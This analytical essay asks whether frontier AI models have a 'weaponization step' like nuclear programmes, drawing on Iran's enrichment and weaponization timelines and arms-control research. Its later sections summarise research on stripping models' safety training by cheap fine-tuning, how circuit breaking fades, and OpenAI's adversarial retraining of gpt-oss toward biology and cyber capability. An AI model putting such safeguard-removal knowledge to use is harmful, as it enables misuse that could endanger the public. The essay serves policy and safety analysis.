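# Does Frontier AI Have a Weaponization Step? Civilian Models, Military Use and the Nuclear Comparison

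## What separates enriched uranium from a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations both get their energy from chain reactions in uranium or plutonium. Some plants that prepare uranium for reactors could be modified to prepare it for bombs, so a state with a large civilian nuclear industry has part of what a weapons programme needs. It still has to turn the material into metal, build an explosive device around it and fit that device to an aircraft or a missile. Specialists call this work weaponization. More generally, a weaponization step is the separate work that turns a civilian capability into a usable weapon, and the weaponization gap is the time that work takes.

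Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are also civilian products with possible military uses. Does a state that has one need to do a comparable amount of separate work before its armed forces can use it? The answer affects, among other things, how much notice rivals would get and whether a state could credibly stop halfway. These ideas come from the nuclear case, which is less clear-cut than it first appears.

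### From uranium to a working weapon

*Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, divides the path to a deliverable nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the nuclear material, building a weapon around it, and integrating that weapon with a delivery system.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning a uranium gas in centrifuges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, research reactors can use 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Weapons can also be made with plutonium. A reactor converts some of the ordinary uranium in its fuel into plutonium,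 which a reprocessing plant then separates chemically. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that one bomb takes 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) cites an estimate that a technically skilled state could build one with much less.

Enriched uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas, but a bomb core is solid metal. Chemists have to convert the gas to metal, and technicians then have to cast and machine it into shape. The Congressional Research Service lists this work among the things Iran may not have enough experience with.

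A weapon also needs a design and explosives. In an implosion weapon, the kind Iran worked on until 2003, a shell of conventional explosive squeezes the core evenly until a chain reaction takes hold. The explosive, the electronics that fire it and the neutron source that starts the reaction have to work together at the right instant. A rough design on paper is no great obstacle. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American college students have produced plausible ones from unclassified information. But a device that an army would accept takes a technical team, special facilities and money. Iraq worked on these non-nuclear parts for several years and had not succeeded by the 1991 Gulf War.

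After assembling a weapon, a state may want to test it. A nuclear test is the most conspicuous step in the sequence, but a state can skip it. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could be highly confident in a relatively simple weapon without a nuclear test, although an implosion design would still need non-nuclear tests of its explosives. Full nuclear tests matter much more for a state that wants thermonuclear weapons or very light warheads for small missiles.

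Delivery by aircraft, ship or truck requires relatively little of the builder, but a ballistic missile requires a smaller warhead, a vehicle that protects it on re-entry into the atmosphere, and proof that the whole system survives launch. *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* (Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between a nuclear device and a nuclear weapon. A device can produce an explosion but may be large and delicate and may need someone to prepare it by hand, whereas a weapon is something that soldiers can store and move safely, deliver reliably and detonate when they mean to. Much of the public disagreement about how close Iran was to "the bomb" arises because some speakers mean a device and others mean a weapon.

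The meaning of "weaponization" also varies. The Carnegie Endowment uses the word only for the last step, assembling finished parts into a deliverable weapon. In most published time estimates, it covers everything after the nuclear material is obtained, which is its meaning here.

### Latency, and two meanings of breakout

In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) describes nuclear latency as how quickly a state that has no nuclear weapons could develop one if it chose to, starting from its current expertise and technology. He distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually develop one without outside help. People often confuse the two, sometimes with absurd results.

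Sagan gives the example of a data set that ranks states by measures such as nitric acid production, car assembly and experience with research reactors. For 2001 it ranked Trinidad and Tobago higher in nuclear latency than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium from its reactor fuel and would test a bomb five years later. The ranking measured industry in general but not whether a state had the material for a bomb. In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons if they had the required material. By 2005 Greenpeace was citing him as saying that 35 to 40 countries could build such weapons in several months.

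Careful estimates of the time needed differ widely. Sagan reviews a 1977 study led by Albert Wohlstetter, which estimated that each of nine states with access to suitable material, including Japan and West Germany, could convert it to metal and design, fabricate and test a weapon within one year if it did these jobs in parallel. A 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues broke a uranium weapon into 196 tasks and concluded that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would still need about four years. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since Wohlstetter's nine states already had access to the material. But Harney's team also assumed that a new nuclear state would copy American habits of testing and reliability, including forty weeks just to finalize the design. A government that was in a hurry or had bought a ready-made design could skip much of this work. Internal rivalries,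 however, might make a programme take longer than any engineer would predict. In Egypt in the 1960s, Nasser kept his nuclear programme underfunded partly because a strong ally of his chief rival ran it.

Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is probably illusory. NSSPI, a nuclear security institute at Texas A&M University, nevertheless set out to build a computational tool to predict a state's latency, with the state's motivation and willingness to spend as inputs. It defined latency as the time to a *deliverable* weapon, a later endpoint than some other definitions use, so two writers' estimates of latency may not be comparable.

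"Breakout" also has a narrow and a wide sense, and the confusion does more damage because the word turns up in headlines. In the narrow sense, breakout time is the time between a state's decision to build a bomb and its having enough weapons-grade material for one. The Congressional Research Service and Iran Watch, a project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, both use the term this way. The wide sense covers everything up to a finished weapon. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that argues for action against Iran, defines breakout as a sprint to build a nuclear weapon. The narrow sense is standard for nuclear programmes, and "breakout time" below always means the time needed to get the material alone.

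### How long Iran would have needed

Iran is the case with the most public numbers. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, it agreed to limit its centrifuges and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, containing at most 3.67 percent uranium-235. Together, these limits meant that for at least ten years Iran would need at least a year to make the material for one weapon at its declared plants.

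The April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing quotes Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under Obama, on why the figure was a year. He wrote that it was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response" to a move towards weapons. A State Department official added that the figure had also helped sell the deal politically.

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded its limits one after another. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Two more accounts give figures for the period around those strikes: *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a comparison of American and Israeli assessments from CSIS, a Washington research centre, and *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources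 say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

| Date of estimate | Whose estimate | Material for one bomb | Device or weapon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, under the agreement | US government | At least one year | About one year, with both jobs in parallel | Congressional Research Service |
| March–April 2022 | US State Department officials | As little as one week | About one year of weaponization work | Congressional Research Service |
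| March 2023 | General Mark Milley | Not separated | "Several months" to an actual weapon | Congressional Research Service |
| February 2025 | FDD | A matter of days | Six months for a crude device; missile-ready weapons in series within two years | FDD |
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | One to two weeks | At least three months for a deliverable weapon | CSIS |
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | Included in the total | Three to six months | Miami Herald |
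| Before June 2025 | Mossad, as reported | Included in the total | 15 days for a crude device | CSIS |
| After June 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence | Included in the total | Nine months to a year | Miami Herald |

Between 2015 and 2022, Iran's estimated breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, fell from at least a year to about a week. The estimate for weaponization stayed at a year. In 2015 American analysts had assumed that Iran would do both jobs at once, so the two one-year tasks would take one year in total. By 2022 weaponization accounted for nearly all the remaining time. Iran could therefore have been a week from breakout and still a year from a weapon.

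The gap between American and Israeli estimates just before the strikes is harder to explain, because analysts in both countries were working from shared intelligence. CSIS attributes it mainly to different endpoints. American analysts tend to estimate the time to a deliverable weapon, including testing and delivery work, while the Israelis estimate the time to a first rudimentary device. CSIS adds that Israeli intelligence leaned towards early warning after the Hamas attack of October 2023 caught it unprepared, whereas the Americans wanted firmer signs.

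This surely explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. FDD, which has no wish to play the danger down, gave Iran six months for a *crude* device, twice the minimum that American analysts reportedly gave for a deliverable one. The estimates must also rest on different assumptions about how much of the work Iran had already done. If enrichment alone takes one to two weeks, as the American estimate had it, the 15-day figure leaves one to eight days to make the core and assemble the device. That is only believable if nearly everything else was ready beforehand.

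Public evidence is mixed on whether Iran has a workable weapon design. According to Iran Watch, documents that Israeli agents seized in 2018 show that Iran had obtained several foreign weapon designs by 2003, refined them and settled on a final version. The IAEA found that Iran had developed detonators, firing equipment and a neutron initiator. But the Congressional Research Service reads IAEA reports as indicating that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system, and the State Department's one-year estimate of 2022 allowed for gaps in Iranian knowledge. The length of the weaponization gap depends on this question, which outsiders have no good way to settle.

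The strikes of June 2025 lengthened the time Iran would need for enrichment. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the American estimate of the time Iran would need to build a weapon rose to between nine months and a year. CSIS suggested that producing the material alone might take roughly one to three months if Iran could still reach its stockpile, and at least six to twelve months if it could not. Sources told Reuters that the war that began in February 2026 changed the American estimate very little, partly because the American attacks were aimed mostly at conventional targets. David Albright, a former inspector, thought that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work, because their practical know-how could be lost even if the underlying knowledge survived.

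All of these numbers are rough estimates. The wartime ones come from anonymous officials and leaks, and Milley never explained the assumptions behind his. In October 2026, the Congressional Research Service called the current timeline for weaponization unclear.

### What the gap supplies

Wolfsthal's year was supposed to give governments time to notice a dash for the bomb, agree on what they had seen and respond. But their warning time is only the part of the gap that remains after they notice, and a proliferator can shorten it without working any faster. Moving uranium out of a monitored store would alert the IAEA, so in FDD's account Iran might do the other work first and move the uranium perhaps only two months before the devices were ready. A six-month gap would then give two months of warning. Warning also depends on having inspectors on site, and their access has worsened. According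 to a November 2026 IAEA report, relayed by JNS in *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, inspectors have not seen the three bombed sites since June 2025 and do not know the exact location of another declared enrichment plant at Isfahan.

Weaponization is also harder than enrichment to pass off as civilian work. A state that enriches uranium can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wants reactor fuel. It would have much more trouble giving an innocent reason for firing shaped explosives around a dummy core of depleted uranium. Dalton and colleagues argue that signs of weapons research can reveal intent more definitely, and earlier in a programme, than work on nuclear fuel does. Governments do treat such signs as evidence of intent. CSIS recounts that by March 2024 American and Israeli sources had reportedly detected new computer modelling and detonation experiments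 in Iran. That July, American intelligence dropped its standard statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device, though it still did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb. The Israelis, who had seen much the same evidence, grew more alarmed and began to seek American support for a strike.

A state can also stop between enriching uranium and building a weapon. According to the United States, Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003 but continued enriching. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic agency, compared the result to a car. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) quotes him as saying that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, "but each one serves its own purpose." A state in this position, which could build a weapon quickly but visibly refrains, is called a threshold state. It gains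 some of the respect that a bomb would bring and can still say that it has no bomb.

Early in 2025 US intelligence agencies agreed that Iran had not crossed that line, but this did not prevent the strikes on Iran in June. Their judgement may no longer hold. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported in July that US intelligence now believes the new supreme leader wants a warhead for a long-range missile. Iran's government says it has no such intention, and in a June 2026 memorandum with the United States it reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons.

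### Where the nuclear picture is weaker than it looks

The difficulty of producing the fissile material mostly holds states back from the bomb, more than weaponization does. The Office of Technology Assessment called production of the material the most difficult stage and, nuclear tests aside, the most visible, and international controls have traditionally concentrated there for that reason. Enrichment plants are complex and expensive. According to historical data that Sagan reproduces, countries that took up centrifuge enrichment needed 14 years on average to reach significant production. Weaponization made up most of the time Iran still needed in 2022 only because Iran had already spent many years on enrichment, which is harder. Some of the warning that people credit to weaponization comes from the production stage before it.

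Weaponization is also fairly easy to hide. FDD says that Iran could do the initial assembly in small, nondescript buildings. Bruce Goodwin, who once ran the nuclear weapons programme at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, told Iran Watch that Iran already has an industry that makes high explosives for ordinary munitions, and that work on a nuclear explosives package could go on inside it without looking any different. Powerful computers and standard machine tools aren't proof either, because many countries have them for other reasons. This weakens the argument from evidence. A test with a dummy core is damning if someone sees it, but much of the other work looks like the normal activity of a country with an arms industry.

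The last weakness is that the line itself has no agreed definition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to manufacture nuclear weapons, but it does not define a nuclear weapon or list the evidence that would show a state was trying to make one. Dalton and colleagues point out that there is no internationally accepted definition of a weapons programme either. They propose a "nuclear firewall", a method for sorting activities into green for peaceful, yellow for dual-use and red for work that only makes sense for weapons.

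The method is to check whether each activity fits the purpose the state gives for it, and then whether the programme as a whole looks like a genuine civilian one. Missing parts of a programme can matter as much as the parts that exist. For example, a country should have to explain why it enriches uranium for its power stations but has no plant to turn it into fuel, or why it has a space programme but no ground stations to communicate with its satellites. The study covers eight areas of weapons research, from detonators to neutron generators, and finds that no single activity cleanly separates a peaceful programme from a military one. Many of these activities have civilian or at least non-nuclear uses. But a state working in all eight areas should attract far more scrutiny than a state working in only one or two.

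Even with uranium, where the physics is well understood and inspectors have decades of experience, separating civilian from military work means judging a pattern of activity. Weaponization takes real work and time, but no one has defined exactly where it begins.

### How a frontier model is made and released

An AI model starts as a very large set of numbers that do nothing useful. To train it, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialized chips, often for months, while a program gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the data well. The resulting numbers, called the model's weights, fit in a set of computer files. Anyone who has those files and enough inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model, can use the model. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and adds safety training,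 which makes it refuse harmful requests. The developer can keep the weights on machines it controls and let customers use the model through a website or programming interface, with filters, monitoring and access rules. These measures and the safety training together are the model's safeguards. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for download, which lets people run this open-weight model on their own machines and change it as they like. The downloaded model keeps its safety training unless someone trains it away, but the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply.

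## What would count as a weaponization step for AI

Iran still needed about a year of weaponization work in 2022, according to American estimates. To determine whether the owner of a frontier model is in a similar position, we first need to define what work would count as weaponization for AI.

A weaponization step for AI is work that a state has to do before its armed forces can use a model for a specified purpose. The work must take appreciable time or money. It must also have little civilian purpose, because otherwise a state could complete it through ordinary civilian work. The step can exist even if outsiders cannot see the work, but then no one gets a warning.

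"Appreciable" has no natural cut-off, but the year that American negotiators wanted in the Iranian case suggests months rather than days. The purpose has to be stated because armies use software for many things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI as systems that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. That definition is reasonable for setting the scope of arms control, but it would include a chatbot that an army clerk used to draft leave forms, even if the army had done nothing more than buy it.

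*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) defines AI weaponization as the intentional use of a system to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or the system's "objective immediate capability" to do so. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would therefore count as weaponized whatever its developer intended. Taken literally, the definition rules out a separate weaponization step for any sufficiently capable model, since the model would be weaponized as soon as it finished training. The paper's threshold is more useful for identifying a step. The harm must be immediate or achievable with trivial modification, so a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can recognize military targets doesn't qualify, and that retraining is the kind of work that would count as a weaponization step.

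### Passing some tests and failing others

Enriching uranium is necessary for a uranium bomb and slow to master, but it also has civilian uses. A full nuclear test has hardly any civilian purpose and is very hard to miss, but it isn't always necessary. Building the explosive device comes closest to meeting all the criteria. A state can't skip it, it takes time, and almost no one else needs a machined core of weapons-grade metal. But much of the work is easy to hide.

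Outsiders' ability to detect a weaponization step depends partly on their instruments. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how British and American weather aircraft, fitted with special paper filters, picked up radioactive traces of a secret Soviet nuclear test. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it until they saw more intelligence. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. An army adopting a model is a different event, but it wouldn't leave airborne traces either.

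A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside a model from its weights, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### The argument that AI lacks the step

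Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, write that the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes "has no analogue for AI". The system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and a tool for writing business emails can write disinformation just as quickly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contains a stronger version, in which every advance in civilian AI "immediately enhances military capabilities". Set out in full, the argument runs:

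1. General models already perform tasks that armed forces need.
2. Turning the models to those tasks costs little.
3. Whatever work remains looks like ordinary civilian work.
4. So holding the model is close to holding the weapon.

There is good evidence that armed forces want the capabilities of general models. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes the growing use of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from inside OpenAI, lists uses that states were exploring, including target recognition, military planning and offensive cyber operations. Refuting the premise would require field trials in which the models did this work too unreliably for an army to depend on them.

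It would also fail if armies got the capabilities that matter from AI other than frontier models. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest portable computers. They also describe a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither case involves a frontier model. If most of the military value lies in systems like these, the first premise holds for AI in general but not for the general-purpose models the argument is about.

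The evidence that civilian models can be converted to military use cheaply comes mostly from work on the model itself. Klyman and Piliero point out that people can strip a model's guardrails easily and inexpensively by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Hickey adds that fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, so a state could convert a civilian model at low cost. But the cost of fine-tuning doesn't include the testing, equipment and staff retraining that a working military system needs. A record of one full conversion, with those steps included, would refute the claim if the conversion took many months or a large part of a defence budget. The Modern War Institute essay gives some reason to expect that result, citing the scholar Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity and the internet, take years or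 decades to spread.

One counterexample would refute the claim that the remaining work looks civilian, but it would have to be work that a military user can't avoid and a civilian has no use for. Hickey mentions fine-tuning a model on satellite and sensor data to detect the movements of an adversary's missiles. That would be hard to present as civilian work such as crop monitoring. But an inspector would have to see the training data to identify it, and a state is unlikely to hand over its reconnaissance images.

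Klyman and Piliero's contrast between nuclear technology and AI is weaker on the nuclear side. They draw the line at enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium, which they say have no peaceful purpose. But Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control, note that a plant for reprocessing radioactive waste could also produce material for a bomb. They say the civilian and military paths overlap "until the final weaponization stage". So AI differs from the nuclear case only if it has no such final stage, which is a narrower contrast than Klyman and Piliero draw.

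Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs some qualification. The claims about usefulness and cost together imply that a state could convert a model quickly, while the claim about appearances implies that rivals wouldn't notice. If only the claim about appearances is false, conversion is still quick but somebody may notice it. "Holding the model" also doesn't specify who holds it. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. A government without its own model has to buy access, compel a company to cooperate, steal the weights or download an open-weight model, and some of these routes are much faster than others.

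### Where conversion costs arise

Hickey uses "convertibility costs" for the difficulty of turning civilian capabilities into military ones. They include research for the military application, combining the model with military hardware, testing it in military conditions and making it work with existing defence systems. He looks for the boundary between civilian and military use in a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build around it and how they deploy those systems.

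The inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing power, and most of them serve civilian and military purposes equally well. Computers that model the climate can also run simulations for military planners. Outsiders might spot a large training run from its electricity and water use and the heat it gives off, but they could not tell from this who would use the result. Chips for use in the field are a partial exception, because armed forces often care more about durability and security than speed. Hickey rates the chance of telling military from civilian use as very low for algorithms, low for data and low to medium for computing power.

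As a model's capabilities become more general, it becomes easier to convert to military use, and a state's intentions become harder to judge. Long-term planning, for example, is useful to both a company and a military command. Hickey contrasts such models with Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan in 2009 to station Aegis in the Black Sea because it posed little threat to Russian missiles. A general model that can predict the path of a medium-range missile may be able to do the same for a long-range one, so its owner can't offer the same assurance that its uses are limited.

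A model can predict a missile's path, but shooting the missile down takes equipment. Making the model work with that equipment raises costs and gives outsiders more to observe. Hickey rates the distinguishability of hardware as high and that of software as medium. Deployment also requires testing the model for the new task and training personnel to work with it. A drone can't wait for answers from a distant data centre, so it has to carry its own computer, and one small enough to fly is less powerful. Military research may require far less adaptation, since an engineer designing a weapon may want much the same model as an engineer designing a car.

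Conversion takes the least effort when only the model has to change, and the most when the model has to work with equipment and people. The premise that conversion takes little effort is therefore well supported for the model alone, but has much less support once equipment and people are involved.

Hickey also proposes a conversion rate. If civilian capabilities improve by *x* percent and military capabilities improve by *y* percent as a result, the rate is *y/x*. For example, if a 20 percent civilian improvement brought a 2 percent military one, the rate would be 0.1. A rate close to 1 would mean that civilian progress turns almost fully into military strength, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* in effect assumes such a rate with no delay. In 2024 Hickey called the actual rate low, because models weren't robust enough for many military settings and armies had barely begun to integrate them.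 He expected it to rise, and his estimate is now dated after two years of rapid progress. The rate is helpful for stating a disagreement, but nobody can calculate it today because nobody has a unit for measuring military capability. It also leaves out how long the military improvement takes to arrive.

### Telling military use from civilian use

Hickey takes the idea of distinguishability, how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, from Vaynman and Volpe. They break it down into four attributes: whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers make them in different ways, whether users deploy them in different patterns, and how fast one turns into the other. Their other dimension is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. (This has nothing to do with integrating a model into a military organisation.)

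The two dimensions cause different problems for arms control. When military and civilian uses look alike, a state needs more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. The host has more to lose by letting inspectors in when a technology is widely used, because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, with the record of attempts to control them.

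| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Naval vessels: agreements that states checked with their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: talk of limits but no agreement |

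Inspectors can walk round an enrichment plant without learning much about the host's tanks and ships, which helps explain why states tolerate inspections. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. They predict that military AI will look like civilian AI from the outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code, and that states will refuse to let inspectors read that code because so many other systems will depend on AI. This is a forecast, and AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied.

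Distinguishability can also change while the underlying technology stays much the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites, so the Americans could tell them apart and dropped the demand. Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to distinguish as docking technology developed, because a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Military and civilian AI could likewise become easier or harder to tell apart, depending on how armed forces deploy it.

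Vaynman and Volpe count conversion speed as part of distinguishability because a slow conversion gives others longer to notice it. Hickey makes the same connection. This is plausible as a tendency, but time and visibility are better kept separate when defining a weaponization step. A state could spend a year adapting and testing a model in a data centre that also runs civilian work, and nobody outside would know. Taking uranium out of a monitored store is quick but obvious. Rivals would get two months of warning from a two-month step they saw on its first day, but only one from a twelve-month step they discovered a month before it ended.

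### A fermenter, a drone and an encryption program

The same tests apply to non-nuclear technologies. A fermenter is a tank in which microbes grow under controlled conditions, and the same tank can grow yeast for beer or a dangerous pathogen without being rebuilt. A weapon would still need the pathogen and a way to spread it, so there may well be a weaponization step, but it doesn't involve changing the tank. Vaynman and Volpe rate the military and civilian uses of biotechnology as hard to distinguish, partly because the agents are microscopic. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no procedures for verifying compliance.

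To become a weapon, a hobby drone needs a grenade and something to release it. The conversion is necessary and has no innocent explanation, but it is quick and cheap, so it fails the test of time and money. Anyone who sees the grenade will probably get no further warning before an attack.

Encryption software needs no conversion for military use, since an army can protect its messages with the same program a bank uses. Vaynman and Volpe leave cryptography out of their study because it supports armed forces without being a weapon or carrying one.

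| Change | Necessary | Takes time or money | Little civilian purpose | Visible to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a bomb from weapons-grade uranium | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In part |
| Growing a pathogen in a brewer's fermenter | Yes, if the brewer makes the weapon | Very little for the tank | In part: vaccine makers grow pathogens too | Hardly |
| Arming a hobby drone | Yes | Very little | Yes | Only close up |
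| Encrypting an army's messages | No change needed | None | None | None |

People who say that AI has no weaponization step could mean that it resembles any of the last three cases, which aren't equally alarming. If a frontier model is like the fermenter, the dangerous work happens elsewhere, and rivals should look for it there. If it is like the drone, there is a clear weaponization step, but a state can complete it in an afternoon. If it is like encryption, the lack of a step matters much less, because there was no separate weapon to build.

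### Whether "weapon" is the right category

The encryption case leads to an objection to the whole inquiry. AI, like arithmetic, has many uses, and most of them aren't weapons. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how long a state needs to weaponize it. Vaynman and Volpe define a weapon as an object that someone uses to injure enemy personnel or damage their equipment. They exclude communications, logistics and technologies that only improve other weapons, so a model that summarizes intelligence reports or plans a convoy would fall outside their study. Their forecast about AI, which they call an enabling technology, therefore goes beyond the cases they examined.

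The objection is right about AI as a whole, but one can still ask the question about each use. How long would a state with a frontier model need before its army could rely on the model to sort intercepted messages, and how long before the model could guide a munition onto a ship? Nobody knows the answers yet, and there is no reason to expect them to be similar. Gupta and Reddie come close to this position when they write that what people do with a model can make it a weapon, but its architecture and training compute don't.

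Gupta and Reddie also suggest how to measure it. Each test would specify a task, the data, the standard of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. For target recognition, evaluators might record how often a system identifies targets correctly when its sensors are failing or an enemy is jamming it. Gupta and Reddie criticize an existing benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because it mainly tests what a model knows, and a model can answer questions about a dangerous procedure without being able to carry it out. Their tests would show what a system can do when it is tested. To measure a weaponization gap, evaluators would also have to time how long a competent team takes to bring the civilian model up to the military standard.

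### Four candidates

Removing safeguards is the most obvious candidate for a weaponization step, since a model that refuses military requests is of little use to an army. If Klyman and Piliero are right about how little removal costs, it doesn't meet the time and money criteria for such a step. It may also be unnecessary, because a state that trains its own model can choose not to train it to refuse military requests.

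For a cyber operation, whether there is a weaponization step depends on how much work remains between using a model to find a flaw in a program and carrying out an attack that serves a military goal. Some of that work may resemble the tests companies run on their own defences, which would make it hard for the work to pass the civilian-purpose test.

Fitting a model into a military organisation could easily take long enough to count as a weaponization step. It means connecting the model to the organisation's data and systems, testing it and retraining staff. A bank that adopts a model does much of this too, so an outsider might struggle to tell what the work was for.

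Building hardware looks most like weaponization in the nuclear sense. An attack that injures people or destroys equipment usually needs a physical object that someone has to make or buy. But the AI inside that object need not be a frontier model, as the small models in Ukraine show.

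## Safeguards as the barrier between release and misuse

Developers forbid some uses of their frontier models, such as attacking computer networks or designing biological weapons, and build safeguards to enforce those bans. A state that wants one of those uses has to get past the safeguards. If doing so took months of specialised work, that work could count as a weaponization step. How long it takes depends on whether the model already has the forbidden ability and on who controls the computers that run it.

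### What safety training leaves in place

A model acquires most of its knowledge during the first and longest stage of training. Safety training comes later, is much shorter and mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests. The model then refuses a question about growing a pathogen, but the biology needed to answer it is still in the weights.

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more training on a related task brings the hidden ability back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, quotes this earlier paper.

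Researchers have also tried to erase dangerous knowledge from models that have already learned it. O'Brien and colleagues say these methods are vulnerable to attack and prone to side effects. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. It did well in their first tests, but its effect wore off quickly during further training that had nothing to do with biology. A business that trained such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the protection accidentally.

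### What removal costs

Removing the safety training from an open-weight model has so far taken little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers can consistently undo the existing techniques for making models resist tampering within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, each step being one small adjustment to the weights. The heaviest attacks in their own study took about 10,000 steps and around 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Those attacks used 305 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), while the original training used 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many. At the same rate, 300 steps would use about one 60,000th of the tokens in the original training.

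Their models were small, and a frontier model would cost more to retrain. But it also costs far more to train originally, so removing its safeguards should still be a tiny fraction of the total cost.

Removing a model's safeguards looks more like breaking a seal than building a bomb. Nuclear inspectors put seals on containers of uranium so that they can tell whether anyone has opened them. Breaking a seal takes moments and doesn't change the uranium inside. Unlike the inspectors, who can find the broken seal, a developer that has published a model's weights can't see what people do with their copies, and it can't recall them.

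Removing safeguards also fails the civilian-purpose test. Developers make versions of their own models that don't refuse, to measure what the models can do, and members of the public make them too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A state might therefore only have to download one.

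### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained the larger of its two versions to be as dangerous as they could make it. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of safety for a model that anyone can retrain.

The researchers assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A small state's intelligence service might fit that description. The researchers played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained the model to stop refusing requests. They also trained one version to do well in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do well in cybersecurity.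 The cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into computer systems set up for practice.

For comparison, they used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". In biology, a model at that level would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, since a determined user might get past the ordinary version's refusals.

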